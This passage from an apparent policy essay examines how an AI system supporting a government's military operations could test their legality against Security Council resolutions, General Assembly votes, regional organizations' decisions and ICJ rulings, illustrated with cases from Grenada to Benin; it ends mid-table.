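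The Council left the phrase "all necessary means" out of Resolution 1441, and the International Law Association committee reports that a clear majority of scholars reject the revival argument. The committee also holds that the Council has either authorized force or it has not, and that there is no such thing as an "implied authorization." This rules out reading permission into a warning of serious consequences. It does not fully answer the revival argument, however, because its defenders relied on an express authorization and claimed that it was still in force. Mills and Trapp respond to that claim in *Submission to the Iraq Inquiry*, pointing out that if an old permission cannot revive, it makes no difference how one reads Resolution 1441.

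The revival argument is a hard test for a language model because every quotation in it is genuine. If a government asked a model for the best legal case, the model could assemble the same chain of quotations and then act on it. The AI could guard against this by requiring a single numbered paragraph of a Council resolution that permits the operation and is in force on the day of the operation. It would also need a rule that a ceasefire set by the Council ends any earlier permission to use force unless the Council renews that permission.

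That rule favors one side of a legal dispute, but most scholars are on that side, and a government that disagrees can ask the Council for a new resolution. The United States and Britain sought one in early 2003 and gave up when they could not get it passed.

### What the Council offers and what the veto costs

The best argument for relying on the Council is that it authorizes an operation in advance, in a written, dated and public decision, whereas the Nuremberg tribunal ruled after the war. The AI can compare a resolution's text with the official record of the meeting and the vote, which makes a forgery hard to pass off as real. No government can issue an authorization alone, because it would need the votes of at least eight other members.

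The government deploying an AI can still have a large part in writing the resolution the AI consults. The United States drafted the Gaza resolution and, according to Chatham House, kept consultations short to limit other members' influence. The force that the resolution authorized operates under the guidance of a Board of Peace that Trump chairs. But the draft needed votes from governments with no stake in the plan, and China and Russia had to choose not to veto it.

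The veto is the more serious problem. If the AI needs Security Council authorization before it helps with an operation, a rival with a permanent seat can block that help by voting no. Duval (2025), in *New UN Resolution on Haiti*, writes that people feared until the last minute that China or Russia would oppose the force. Under this test, a veto would have made an American AI refuse to support a mission that Haiti's own government wanted. China let the Libya resolution pass out of regard for the Arab League and the African Union. Whether a resolution passes depends on considerations like these, which are weak evidence of whether the operation deserves authorization.

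Under this test, the AI refuses when there is no resolution, so a permanent member gains nothing from its own veto. Russia's veto in February 2022 would not have given a Russian AI permission to help with the invasion. The veto would protect a permanent member if the designer reversed the default, so that the AI proceeded until the Council ordered the state to stop, because the member could veto any such order. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The reversed rule would restrain India's AI more than Britain's, unless a permanent member used its veto to protect India.

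The threat of a veto can also make resolutions harder for an AI to interpret, because drafters may remove wording that a permanent member objects to, as they did with the reference to Chapter VII in the resolution on northern Iraq. Mandates may therefore be least precise for the most contested operations.

### Requiring authorization only where self-defence is not claimed

A restraint that requires authorization in every case is stricter than the Charter. An AI that waited for a resolution would refuse to help a country under missile attack, or a government sending troops at a neighbour's valid invitation. A permanent member of the Council could also attack first and then veto any resolution that would let the victim's AI respond. Some lawyers think the Council's endorsement is politically desirable even in self-defence, as the International Law Association committee notes, but the law does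 not require it.

As with the default rule, the repair is to make the test depend on the legal ground that the government claims:

- If the government claims self-defence, the AI does not ask for a resolution and checks the conditions for self-defence instead.
- If the government says that the host state has invited its forces, the AI checks the invitation.
- If it relies on any other ground, the AI helps only when a resolution in force covers the operation.

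The repaired test still blocks some important uses of force. A government could not use its AI to invade a country to stop atrocities there, to punish an earlier attack or to enforce the Council's old demands on its own initiative. It also could not go ahead in the hope that the Council would approve afterwards. The International Law Association committee doubts that the Council has ever authorized force retrospectively, and rejects the claim that the Council's later action in Kosovo endorsed the intervention there.

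If the test also accepts self-defence, it returns most of the judgments to the government deploying the AI, because that government chooses which legal ground to claim. Once it claims self-defence, its lawyers decide whether there was an armed attack, whether a threat is close enough to justify acting first, and how much force is necessary.

An AI using the repaired test would have rejected the revival argument for invading Iraq in 2003. But the Bush administration also claimed a right to act against remote threats, so it could have presented the same invasion to the AI as self-defence. The AI would then have helped, unless it had some other way to test that claim.

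The Council keeps a limited role even in self-defence. The Article 51 letter commits a government to a public account of what happened, which the AI could compare with the facts its operators supplied. A mismatch would be a good reason to escalate the matter. The AI could also watch for Council measures that end the right of self-defence. But a permanent member can veto those measures to protect its own false claim of self-defence or an ally's.

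## Using General Assembly majorities where the Council is blocked

When a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto to protect its own war or an ally's, other governments can still condemn that war in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Because the Assembly can only make recommendations, a designer has to decide how much weight an AI should give to Assembly votes.

### What the Assembly can do

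According to United Nations University's *Responses to Use of Force* (2024), the Assembly's recommendations have coercive effect only if the Council takes them up. Johnson's *Uniting for Peace* (2014) points out that states are free to follow them or not. A government could therefore decide in advance to follow some of them and build that decision into its AI.

A breach of the Charter makes a war unlawful, not an Assembly vote. The vote is evidence of how other governments apply the Charter to the facts.

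The Assembly's best-known procedure dates from the Korean War, when disagreement among the permanent members blocked the Council. Under the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), if such a disagreement keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly takes up the matter immediately. It can then recommend collective measures, including armed force in the case of a breach or an act of aggression.

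If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours in an emergency special session. Either a majority of UN members or any nine Council members can call one, and no permanent member can veto the Council's request. The Council called the session on Ukraine two days after Russia's veto. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) lists eleven such sessions, seven of them at the Council's request.

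The International Court of Justice has described Uniting for Peace as a procedure for using powers the Assembly already had under the Charter. An AI therefore has no reason to treat emergency sessions differently from regular ones. *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations* (Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse, 2026) examined 46 conflicts on which the Assembly had passed resolutions since 1950 and found that only 18 went through an emergency session. The Assembly condemned the American invasions of Grenada and Panama in regular sessions.

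### The Definition of Aggression

The Charter tells the Council to determine when an act of aggression has occurred but does not define the term. Members of the Assembly adopted the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), also known as Resolution 3314, without a vote. It defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. Article 3 lists acts that qualify:

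- invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it, or annexing it by force;
- bombarding it;
- blockading its ports or coasts;
- attacking its armed forces, or its merchant or civil air fleet;
- using troops stationed there by agreement in breach of that agreement, or keeping them there after it ends;
- letting another state use one's own territory for aggression against a third;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out attacks of comparable gravity, or being substantially involved in such attacks.

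The list is not exhaustive. According to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a legal introduction to the text, the drafters reached agreement after narrowing the last item, which in earlier proposals covered organizing and supporting armed groups as well as sending them.

Unlike a vote, the Definition is available before any fighting starts. An AI could compare a request with the list and start a legal check if it found a match. The list would catch some requests that a search for invasions and air strikes would miss, such as a plan to let an ally launch an attack from a local airfield. A match does not settle whether the operation is lawful. A country that bombs the launchers being used to attack it is bombarding foreign territory, which is on the list, but the Definition preserves the right of self-defence.

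Article 2 adds that the first use of armed force "in contravention of the Charter" is prima facie evidence of aggression, meaning it counts as proof unless rebutted. The Council may still decide otherwise, for example because the incident was too minor. Crimes of War calls this presumption "perhaps circular". The criticism is fair, because the AI could apply the presumption only if it already knew that the first strike broke the Charter, which is usually the point in dispute.

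A designer could use a simpler version, in which an AI asked to help its government strike first does not proceed unless the government establishes its legal ground to human reviewers. This goes beyond the text of Article 2. It also gives governments a reason to claim that the other side fired first, so the AI would still need its own evidence of who did.

### Which resolutions count as a finding

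Searching for the word "aggression" would miss many of the Assembly's findings. The Assembly used the word to describe China's intervention in Korea in 1951, Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But Gaston and colleagues found that it more often refers to parts of the definition of aggression, such as territorial integrity, without using the word. For example, it called the interventions in Grenada and Panama "a flagrant violation of international law".

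A better test would require a numbered paragraph that identifies a particular use of force and describes it as aggression or a violation of the Charter or international law. Requiring the paragraph to name the state responsible would be too strict. In the UN General Assembly resolution on Grenada, the paragraph condemning the "armed intervention" does not mention the United States, so the AI would have to work out whose troops intervened.

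The AI should not treat a general call for a ceasefire as a finding. In February 2026 Ukraine itself introduced a resolution demanding an immediate ceasefire, which passed by 107 votes to 12 (United Nations, *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*, 2026). A Ukrainian AI that obeyed every ceasefire demand would have stopped helping to defend the country while Russia's attack continued.

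The AI also has to work out which states and operations a finding covers. In *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine and separately deplored Belarus's involvement in "this unlawful use of force". An AI working for Belarus should therefore treat the finding as covering Belarus's part in the invasion. The finding would not stop a Russian AI from helping to defend Russia's own territory, and it would not apply to an unrelated Russian operation elsewhere.

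### Two thirds of what?

The Assembly's two-thirds rule looks only at votes for and against and ignores abstentions, as WSVN's *UN assembly votes to demand that Russia stop war in Ukraine* explains. If *y* members vote for a resolution and *n* vote against, it passes when *y* is at least twice *n*. A designer could instead compare *y* with the whole membership. The two measures give very different results for the same votes:

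| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Share of votes cast | Share of all members | Extra votes against needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada, 2 November 1983 | 108, 9, 27 | 92.3% | 68.4% of 158 | 46 |
| Panama, 29 December 1989 | 75, 20, 40 | 78.9% | 47.2% of 159 | 18 |
| Ukraine, 2 March 2022 | 141, 5, 35 | 96.6% | 73.1% of 193 | 66 |
| Ukraine, 24 February 2025 | 93, 18, 65 | 83.8% | 48.2% of 193 | 29 |

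The totals come from United Nations University's *Grenada (1983)* (2024) and from the UN General Assembly's *Effects of the military intervention by the United States of America* (1989), record of the 2022 vote and *Advancing a comprehensive, just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025). The last column assumes the number of votes in favour stays the same.

All four resolutions easily won two thirds of the votes cast, but those on Panama in 1989 and Ukraine in 2025 had the support of less than half of the membership. The difference comes from members that abstained or did not vote. They don't count under the Assembly's own rule, but measuring support as a share of the membership has the same effect as counting them as no votes. In February 2025 only 18 governments voted against Ukraine's text, but another 82 abstained or did not vote. Republika's *UN General Assembly condemns Russia’s war by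 large majority* notes that some members cannot vote because they owe the UN money, and it would be odd to count their missing votes as support for an invasion.

The Assembly's rule has its own weakness because it sets no minimum number of votes in favour. In theory, a resolution could pass by 20 votes to 10 if everyone else abstained. An AI that halted a military campaign because of 20 votes would be hard to defend to the government using it.

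One workable design would use both measures. If a finding passes with two thirds of the votes cast, the AI escalates requests that the finding covers. If more than half of all members also voted for it, the AI refuses those requests. Under this rule, an American AI would have refused to help with the Grenada operation after the vote and escalated requests about Panama. A Russian AI would have refused to help with the invasion of Ukraine from 2 March 2022. Raising the threshold for refusal to two thirds of the membership would change none of these results.

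The 2025 vote also raises the question of whether the AI should use the first finding or the latest vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Upholds Ukraine's Territorial Integrity*, a similar resolution had received 141 votes in February 2023. Two years later the United States had changed sides and support had dropped to 93. An AI that followed the latest vote would have relaxed its restraint on Russia, although Russia was still the invader. It would be better for a finding to stand until the force it covers ends or the Assembly withdraws the finding by the same majority.

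### Late votes, blocs, population and pressure

The Assembly usually votes after the fighting has begun. Gaston and colleagues found that emergency sessions passed resolutions just under 17 days after a veto on average, while regular sessions took 2.2 months. The Assembly voted on Grenada eight days after the invasion began, the same day the American operation ended. It took about seven months to respond to the United States' 1986 bombing of Libya. An AI judging a raid or short invasion therefore has to rely on the Definition and its other checks.

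The Assembly's delay matters much less in a long war. It condemned the invasion of Ukraine on the seventh day of the war, so a Russian AI bound by that vote would have withheld its help for more than 99 percent of the first four years. Uniting for Peace also covers threats to the peace, so members could meet while an army was still gathering at a border, but they would have to be willing to judge an attack that had not yet happened.

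Governments also vote in blocs and can trade support on one issue for support on another. The Gulf states abstained together on Ukraine in February 2026, saying they were helping with the diplomacy. Israel probably has the strongest reason to worry about hostile majorities, since five of the eleven emergency sessions have concerned wars it fought or territory it occupied. A two-thirds requirement helps because no single regional bloc can reach it against determined opposition. A designer could also require some support from every region, but that would let any region block a finding.

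The number of sessions about a state does not show that any particular finding was wrong. The AI could compare the Assembly's findings with those of other authorities, such as the Council, which also condemned Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor. When the authorities disagree, the AI would have good reason to escalate.

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so a tiny island counts as much as India. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, both abstained in the March 2022 vote on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Equal voting suits decisions about the use of force because the ban on force protects states, especially small ones, which are least able to defend themselves. It would be a serious flaw if the Assembly were making laws for individuals. Weighting votes by population would give the greatest say to some of the countries most able to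 invade their neighbours.

A government may abstain or stay away because it is afraid to vote as it would like. Before the February 2025 vote, the United States urged other countries to reject Ukraine's text, as Arab News' *UN General Assembly backs EU over US in rival resolutions* reports. It is hard to tell how many of the 65 abstentions resulted from this pressure, since some governments may have sincerely thought the text would hurt the peace talks. Counting only yes and no votes reduces the problem, because pressure to abstain can then defeat a resolution only if it removes enough supporters. Defeating Ukraine's text would have taken 29 more no votes.

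American pressure also had limits that day. The United States proposed a rival text that did not mention the invasion. Members amended it to say that Russia had invaded Ukraine and adopted it by 93 votes to 8, with the United States abstaining. A year later, an American attempt to remove language on territorial integrity lost by 69 votes to 11, according to Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026).

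Pressure and indifference can keep the General Assembly from voting on a war at all. Members did not call an emergency session over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003. United Nations University found that statements on aggression became less common after 2000, with Ukraine as the main exception. An AI should therefore not treat the absence of a finding as approval, and should apply its default rule instead.

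### Permission or stop signal

A General Assembly recommendation does not create a new exception to the Charter's ban on force. But Uniting for Peace mentions armed force, in a phrase Johnson calls the most controversial part of the resolution, so a government could argue that a two-thirds vote should also count as permission. This argument has some appeal when a veto blocks help for people facing mass killing, since such a vote would be far better evidence of international support than the government's own word.

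The Assembly has rarely recommended force, and most of the clearest cases had another possible legal basis. In 1951 it urged states to keep assisting the UN action in Korea, which the Council had already supported. In 1994 it called on states to help Bosnia defend itself and cited Article 51. It also urged Britain to use force against a rebel government in Southern Rhodesia, which was still a British colony. In such cases, an AI could usually reach its answer by checking for Council authorization, self-defence or the territorial government's authority, without treating the Assembly's vote as permission.

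Namibia is harder to explain this way. In 1981 the Assembly called for military assistance to the movement fighting South Africa's occupation. The International Law Association committee counts arming rebels abroad as a use of force, so an AI that accepted Assembly permission might have shipped weapons based on a recommendation alone. Supporters could answer that South Africa had no right to be in Namibia and that its people were entitled to help. The AI should refer a dispute like that to the reviewers, with the Assembly's resolution as evidence.

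Assembly resolutions work better as grounds for an AI to refuse help than as authorization to use force. The AI can act on a clear finding against an operation without waiting for the Council, and its refusal doesn't depend on the Assembly having any power to authorize force. The refusal should cover the condemned operation on foreign territory and leave the AI free to help repel attacks on the state's own soil. Otherwise, a mistaken or hostile majority could leave a country unable to defend itself.

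A stop signal could still block some operations that many people would support. After Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people, the Assembly called for foreign forces to withdraw. That resolution might not meet the strict test for a finding, but a slightly stronger one would, and a Vietnamese AI bound by it would have refused to help keep the Khmer Rouge from returning.

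## Using regional organizations as intermediate authorities

A designer who finds the Security Council too easily blocked and the General Assembly too slow could turn to a regional organization. Neighbouring governments often know more about a crisis and can act within hours. The twelve-member Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ordered troops into Benin in December 2025 on the same day soldiers there tried to seize power. But the UN Charter gives regional bodies only limited authority over the use of force.

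### The limits set by Chapter VIII

Chapter VIII of the United Nations Charter encourages regional organizations to settle local disputes peacefully and lets the Security Council use them to enforce its decisions. Under Article 53, they may take "no enforcement action" without the Council's authorization. Article 54 requires them to keep the Council fully informed of what they are doing or planning. Rawat and Sinha (2026) write in *Reading Article 53 Against the Practice It No Longer Describes* that the drafters were thinking of the regional pacts of the 1920s and 1930s, which answered to no central body and failed to prevent the Second World War.

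Article 53 of the UN Charter exempts certain measures against "enemy states" from the requirement for Security Council authorization. These are countries that fought any of the Charter's signatories in the Second World War. The General Assembly recognized in 1995 that this exemption was obsolete, but it is still in the text. An AI that read the article literally might conclude that some alliances can act against Germany or Japan without asking the Council.

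The proviso creates a dilemma for a regional test. If the AI requires both regional approval and a Council resolution, a veto still blocks the operation even when the regional body approves. If the AI accepts regional approval alone, it will sometimes help with operations that Article 53 forbids. Governments also can't escape the ban on force by acting as a group. The Lieber Institute's *The Niger Coup and the Prospect of ECOWAS Military Intervention* points out that customary law binds ECOWAS itself, while the Charter binds its members.

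However, the proviso covers only enforcement, which means coercing a state that has not consented. Governments have tried to get around it by obtaining consent in advance, seeking the Council's approval afterwards, and relying on collective self-defence.

### Consent, later approval and collective self-defence

Rawat and Sinha report that most scholars think Article 53 does not cover operations that the host state has agreed to. A state could give that agreement years ahead by treaty. Niger, for example, ratified a 1999 ECOWAS protocol that provides for intervention when someone overthrows an elected government. So when soldiers removed President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, ECOWAS could argue that Niger had already consented.

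Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is enough, and Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, sets out both sides. One side argues that states can bind themselves for the future, and that a treaty against coups would be useless if the coup's leaders could cancel it the next morning. The other side can cite the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, which has suggested that the state must confirm its consent when the occasion arises and may revoke it. Article 103 of the Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. Niyo answers that force used with genuine consent does not breach the Charter, so Article 103 does not apply. That is correct if the old consent is still genuine, but the two sides disagree about whether it is.

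The Ezulwini Consensus, the African Union's 2005 position, held that the UN Security Council could approve urgent regional interventions "after the fact". This has some support in practice, since the Council praised ECOWAS after its interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone. But the International Law Association committee distinguishes condoning force from authorizing it. Even if later approval were valid, an AI could only predict it when the troops set out, and could rely on it only from the day the Council gave it.

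In Resolution 2719 (2023), the Council agreed that UN members' contributions could pay up to 75 percent of the cost of operations led by the African Union. Rawat and Sinha argue that the Council now decides whether to fund regional forces after others have decided to deploy them. They acknowledge that funding an operation is legally distinct from authorizing it, and the resolution reserves the money for operations that the Council authorizes case by case. An AI checking whether an operation is authorized should therefore look for the paragraph that authorizes it and ignore promises of funding.

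Collective self-defence has the firmest legal basis, because it needs no prior approval from the UN Security Council. The *Collective Security Treaty* (1992), the founding text of the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization, treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The others must help at the victim's request and inform the Council immediately. Whether this help is lawful depends on the attack and the request, not on the alliance's decision, but that decision could still be useful evidence. An AI might require such a decision before accepting its government's claim that an ally is under attack, provided that the other members were free to disagree.

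### Who decides, and by what majority

The main regional organizations differ a good deal in how hard it is to obtain a decision for force:

| Organization | Who decides | Majority | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Assembly of heads of state and government | Consensus, or two thirds of all members | War crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity; a member's request |
| ECOWAS | Mediation and Security Council of nine members | Two thirds of those present | Aggression, internal conflict that threatens the region, mass abuses, coups, "any other situation" |
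| NATO | North Atlantic Council, with every member represented | Consensus | Armed attack on a member; other crises if all agree |
| Organization of American States | Foreign ministers of states in the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact | Two thirds of the treaty's parties | Armed attack; other threats to peace in the Americas |
| CSTO | Heads of member states | Consensus | Armed attack on a member or a threat to its security |

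Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act is the clearest example of advance consent. By joining, each member accepts the Union's right to intervene on its territory in response to three kinds of grave crime. If the leaders cannot reach consensus, they need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 37 of 55, to intervene. They later adopted an amendment adding any "serious threat to legitimate order" as a ground for intervention, which could cover a coup, but *Evolving Role of ECOWAS and the SADC in Peace Operations* notes that too few members had ratified it for it to take effect. The Union is also cautious in practice. In 2015 it planned a force for Burundi but held back, with neither the government's consent nor the Council's authorization.

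ECOWAS has a much lower threshold. Under its *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention* (1999), six of the council's nine members make a quorum, and two thirds of those present can authorize an intervention, so four governments are enough. *Writing the Script?* (Hartmann and Striebinger, 2015) points out that these governments can decide to intervene against the will of the target state. The Protocol requires ECOWAS only to inform the United Nations.

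The last ground in the Protocol, "any other situation" that the council chooses, is a poor basis for claiming consent because members could not have known what they were agreeing to when they signed. An AI should accept advance consent only for the specific grounds that the treaty lists, such as an attempted coup, and escalate anything that depends on the open clause.

### When one member dominates

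A powerful state may be able to get approval from an alliance whose other members depend on it. The United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic in April 1965 and then asked the Organization of American States to turn the operation into an inter-American force. The proposal passed on 6 May with exactly the 14 votes it needed, including one from the delegate of a Dominican government that had already fallen.

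The rules of the CSTO, Russia's own alliance, require consensus, but in June 2009 the organization approved a rapid reaction force although Belarus and Uzbekistan did not sign. Ivanova (2021) describes this as a breach of those rules. RANE's *Russia Remakes the CSTO* (2012) reports that Russia was planning to let only members with an interest in a decision vote on it, because Uzbekistan kept blocking closer integration. Uzbekistan suspended its membership later in 2012. A designer who relied on the consensus rule as it stood in 2008 would have overestimated how well it protected the smaller members.

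Nigeria is the dominant member of ECOWAS, the West African bloc. Mutsuji concludes that the interventions of the 1990s owed much to particular members using the ECOWAS framework for their own operations. Nigeria still has a central role in the bloc's plans for a stabilisation force, whose equipment was kept for a long time in a Nigerian barracks, according to allAfrica's *Ecowas to Deploy Regional Stabilisation Force in 2027* (2026). This influence may be benign, since the force needs aircraft and smaller neighbours may want Nigeria to supply them.

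An AI could test whether the deploying state controls an organization by removing that state's vote and recounting. The Dominican resolution would have failed this test, since it had no votes to spare. But the test is useless for NATO and the CSTO, where a unanimous decision stays unanimous after one vote is removed. For these alliances, a designer would need to ask whether the other members have ever refused the dominant state something it badly wanted. NATO did not join the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which France and Germany opposed, so American approval is evidently not always enough. People outside the deploying government would have to make this political judgment before a crisis and review it from time to time.

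### A possible rule, applied to four interventions

These considerations suggest a rule for cases in which the AI has no Council resolution or claim of self-defence to check. The AI may rely on a regional decision only if the deploying state did not control it and the target state is a member that consented in advance. The AI may then help within the terms of that consent. No organization has adopted such a rule.

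On 7 August 1990, after civil war had reached Liberia's capital, a committee of five ECOWAS members decided to send a force. It landed on 24 August without the Council's authorization. ECOWAS relied on a request from President Samuel Doe, who, as Niyo notes, had by then lost effective control of the country. Nigeria sat on the committee and supplied most of the troops, so its AI would probably have failed the control test. Advance consent was also doubtful, because the 1999 Protocol did not exist yet and an older defence pact promised help against an armed threat or aggression, which covers a civil war only if one treats the rebels as a foreign attack.

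The rule would therefore have kept a Nigerian AI out of an operation that other governments largely welcomed. The International Law Association committee records that the intervention aimed to end massive atrocities and drew no international condemnation as a breach of the ban on force. A designer could reduce this drawback by having the AI escalate such cases to reviewers instead of refusing them, but the reviewers would then be deciding whether to depart from the Charter.

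NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. All nineteen NATO members had agreed, but the UN Security Council had not authorized force. Two days later, the Council rejected, by 12 votes to 3, a Russian draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Defenders of the campaign can reasonably cite both decisions as evidence that many governments thought it justified. But neither amounted to consent by Yugoslavia, and the Council did not authorize the bombing by declining to demand its end. Because Yugoslavia did not belong to NATO, an American AI under this rule would have refused to help, regardless of how much influence Washington had over its allies.

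President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. On 17 December, ECOWAS leaders promised to take "all necessary measures" to enforce the result. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath in neighbouring Senegal on 19 January 2017 and appealed for help. About 7,000 troops, most of them Senegalese, crossed the border within hours. The UN Security Council called for a political solution that day but did not authorize force. The troops paused while mediators talked to Jammeh, who left the country two days later.

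A Senegalese AI would have had a reasonable case for helping. Regional leaders had made the decision, and The Gambia was a member of ECOWAS. The case was weakest on the ground for intervention, because the Protocol covers the overthrow of an elected government and Barrow had not yet formed one. The AI should have escalated the plans in December, which would have given reviewers a month to consider them. After 19 January they would also have had Barrow's invitation, although he controlled almost nothing in the country.

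On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* recounts that Talon's government asked for help and that Nigeria responded with air strikes and troops. ECOWAS's *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025) announced that the bloc's chair had ordered a force from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana to support the government and its army.

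The attempted coup meets the Protocol's criteria, but it is harder to check whether the procedure was followed. The Protocol requires a two-thirds vote, and the statement mentions only "consultation" among the council's members. The chair was the president of Sierra Leone, one of the countries sending troops. An AI applying the rule strictly would have escalated the question of control. But it could have helped Benin without the rule, because a government still in office had asked for assistance. The regional decision was most useful here as a second source confirming that the invitation was genuine.

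The rule also gives odd results when several states take part. In Liberia, an AI deployed by Ghana might have passed the control test that one deployed by Nigeria failed, although both countries were acting on the same decision. If Nigeria dominated that decision, the decision was weak evidence for Ghana's AI as well. It would be better to ask whether any participating state controlled the decision.

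Niger in 2023 is the hardest case for the rule, because the elected president was a prisoner and the soldiers in control rejected intervention. ECOWAS gave them a week to restore him and threatened force, but never invaded. Niger had ratified the Protocol, which lists a coup as one of the grounds for intervention. If no state had controlled the decision, the rule would have let an AI help invade a country whose effective government objected, based on a theory of consent that lawyers dispute. The AI should escalate the decision in that situation, even when the treaty's terms are met.

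A government that expects intervention can also leave the organization. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all run by military governments, completed their withdrawal from ECOWAS on 29 January 2025. Under this rule, a new ECOWAS decision to use force against any of them would no longer count.

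## Using the case law of the International Court of Justice

The Security Council, the General Assembly and regional organizations consist of governments, which can vote on a war without giving a legal reason. The fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) must explain their decisions. Their explanations often state rules that apply beyond the dispute, so an AI could consult them before any fighting starts. But the Court has ruled on few wars, and each time it left important questions undecided.

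### What the Court can decide, and how quickly

The Court settles legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions to certain international bodies, as the ICJ's *Handbook* (2019) explains. It can hear a case against a state only if that state consents. A state can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes about its meaning to the Court, or by filing a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for any case brought by another declaring state. Lawyers call jurisdiction based on these declarations compulsory, although states choose whether to file them.

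In February 2026, Iceland filed a declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, which brought the number of participating states to 75, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France and the United States withdrew their declarations, and neither Russia nor the People's Republic of China has ever filed one. A declaration may also commit a state to less than it seems to. Canada narrowed its own in 2023 and now requires six months' written notice before another state sues, which Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards as an effective withdrawal.

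Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case. Advisory opinions are not binding. A designer who makes an AI follow the Court's judgments and opinions would give them more weight than the law requires. That is a reasonable choice, because the judges seldom depart from their earlier rulings.

Four rulings contain most of what the Court has decided about self-defence:

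| Case | How it reached the Court | Filed | Decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | Declarations and a 1956 treaty | 9 April 1984 | 27 June 1986 | 2 years 2 months |
| Oil Platforms (Iran v. United States) | A 1955 treaty | 2 November 1992 | 6 November 2003 | 11 years |
| Wall opinion | A request from the General Assembly | 10 December 2003 | 9 July 2004 | 7 months |
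| Congo v. Uganda | Declarations | 23 June 1999 | 19 December 2005 | 6 years 6 months |

The dates come from the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 9 July 2004* (2004) and *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005). The Court has not become noticeably faster since. Its judges had spent seven years on a genocide case against Myanmar when they announced a date for the ruling, according to AFP's *Top UN court to rule Nov 19 on Myanmar's Rohingya genocide case* (2026).

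The Court can act sooner by ordering provisional measures, which bind the parties while a case is pending. It issued such an order to Congo and Uganda twelve days after Congo asked for one, but by then the war had been going on for almost two years.

A government cannot ask the Court whether an attack it is planning would be lawful. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion, but few armies would wait seven months for the answer. An AI therefore has to use past rulings to predict what the Court would decide.

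### Ukraine v. Russia and the limits of consent

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine could not ask the Court whether the invasion was lawful, because Russia had not consented to a case on that question. But both states belonged to the 1948 Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty. Russia had justified the invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in its east. Ukraine argued that the accusation was false and gave Russia no right to use force.

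On 16 March 2022, eighteen days after Ukraine filed its case, the Court ordered Russia by 13 votes to 2 to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 the Court decided it could rule on whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not on whether the invasion was lawful. It reasoned that invading on a false charge of genocide does not in itself violate the Genocide Convention, though it may well violate other rules of international law.

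A Russian AI that obeyed provisional measures would have stopped helping with the invasion on 16 March, two weeks after the General Assembly's vote. The 2024 ruling should not have led it to resume, because the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction over the invasion, not that the invasion was lawful. An AI that confused the two would treat every case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction as permission to use force.

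Recent rulings have had similar limits. In May 2025 the Court dismissed Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates, which Sudan accused of arming a paramilitary force that was committing genocide. The Emirates had opted out of the Genocide Convention's clause on disputes, so the judges did not assess the evidence. AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports that Germany has also objected to the Court's jurisdiction, in a case where Nicaragua accuses it of facilitating genocide through its support for Israel.

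Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) reports that the Court ruled on the merits of the Myanmar case in November 2026 and found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the Court's first such finding against any state. In *An ICJ Case and Genocidal Intent in Russia’s War on Ukraine*, Donets, Farbstein and Tyler (2026) had expected the case to test legal points that matter for judging whether Russia's war is genocidal. But a state can start an illegal war without committing genocide, so the ruling gives an AI little help in judging a decision to use force.

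### Nicaragua and the threshold for an armed attack

In the 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan waters and armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was arming rebels. The ICJ rejected this claim in 1986 and set out what counts as an armed attack.

A state commits an armed attack when its own forces attack across a border. It can also commit one by sending armed bands, if the "scale and effects" of their operation would have made it an armed attack by regular troops and not "a mere frontier incident". Supplying rebels with weapons falls short of this. The Court's distinctions fit in a table that an AI could apply:

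| What the other state has done | Classification | May the victim use force abroad? | May an ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
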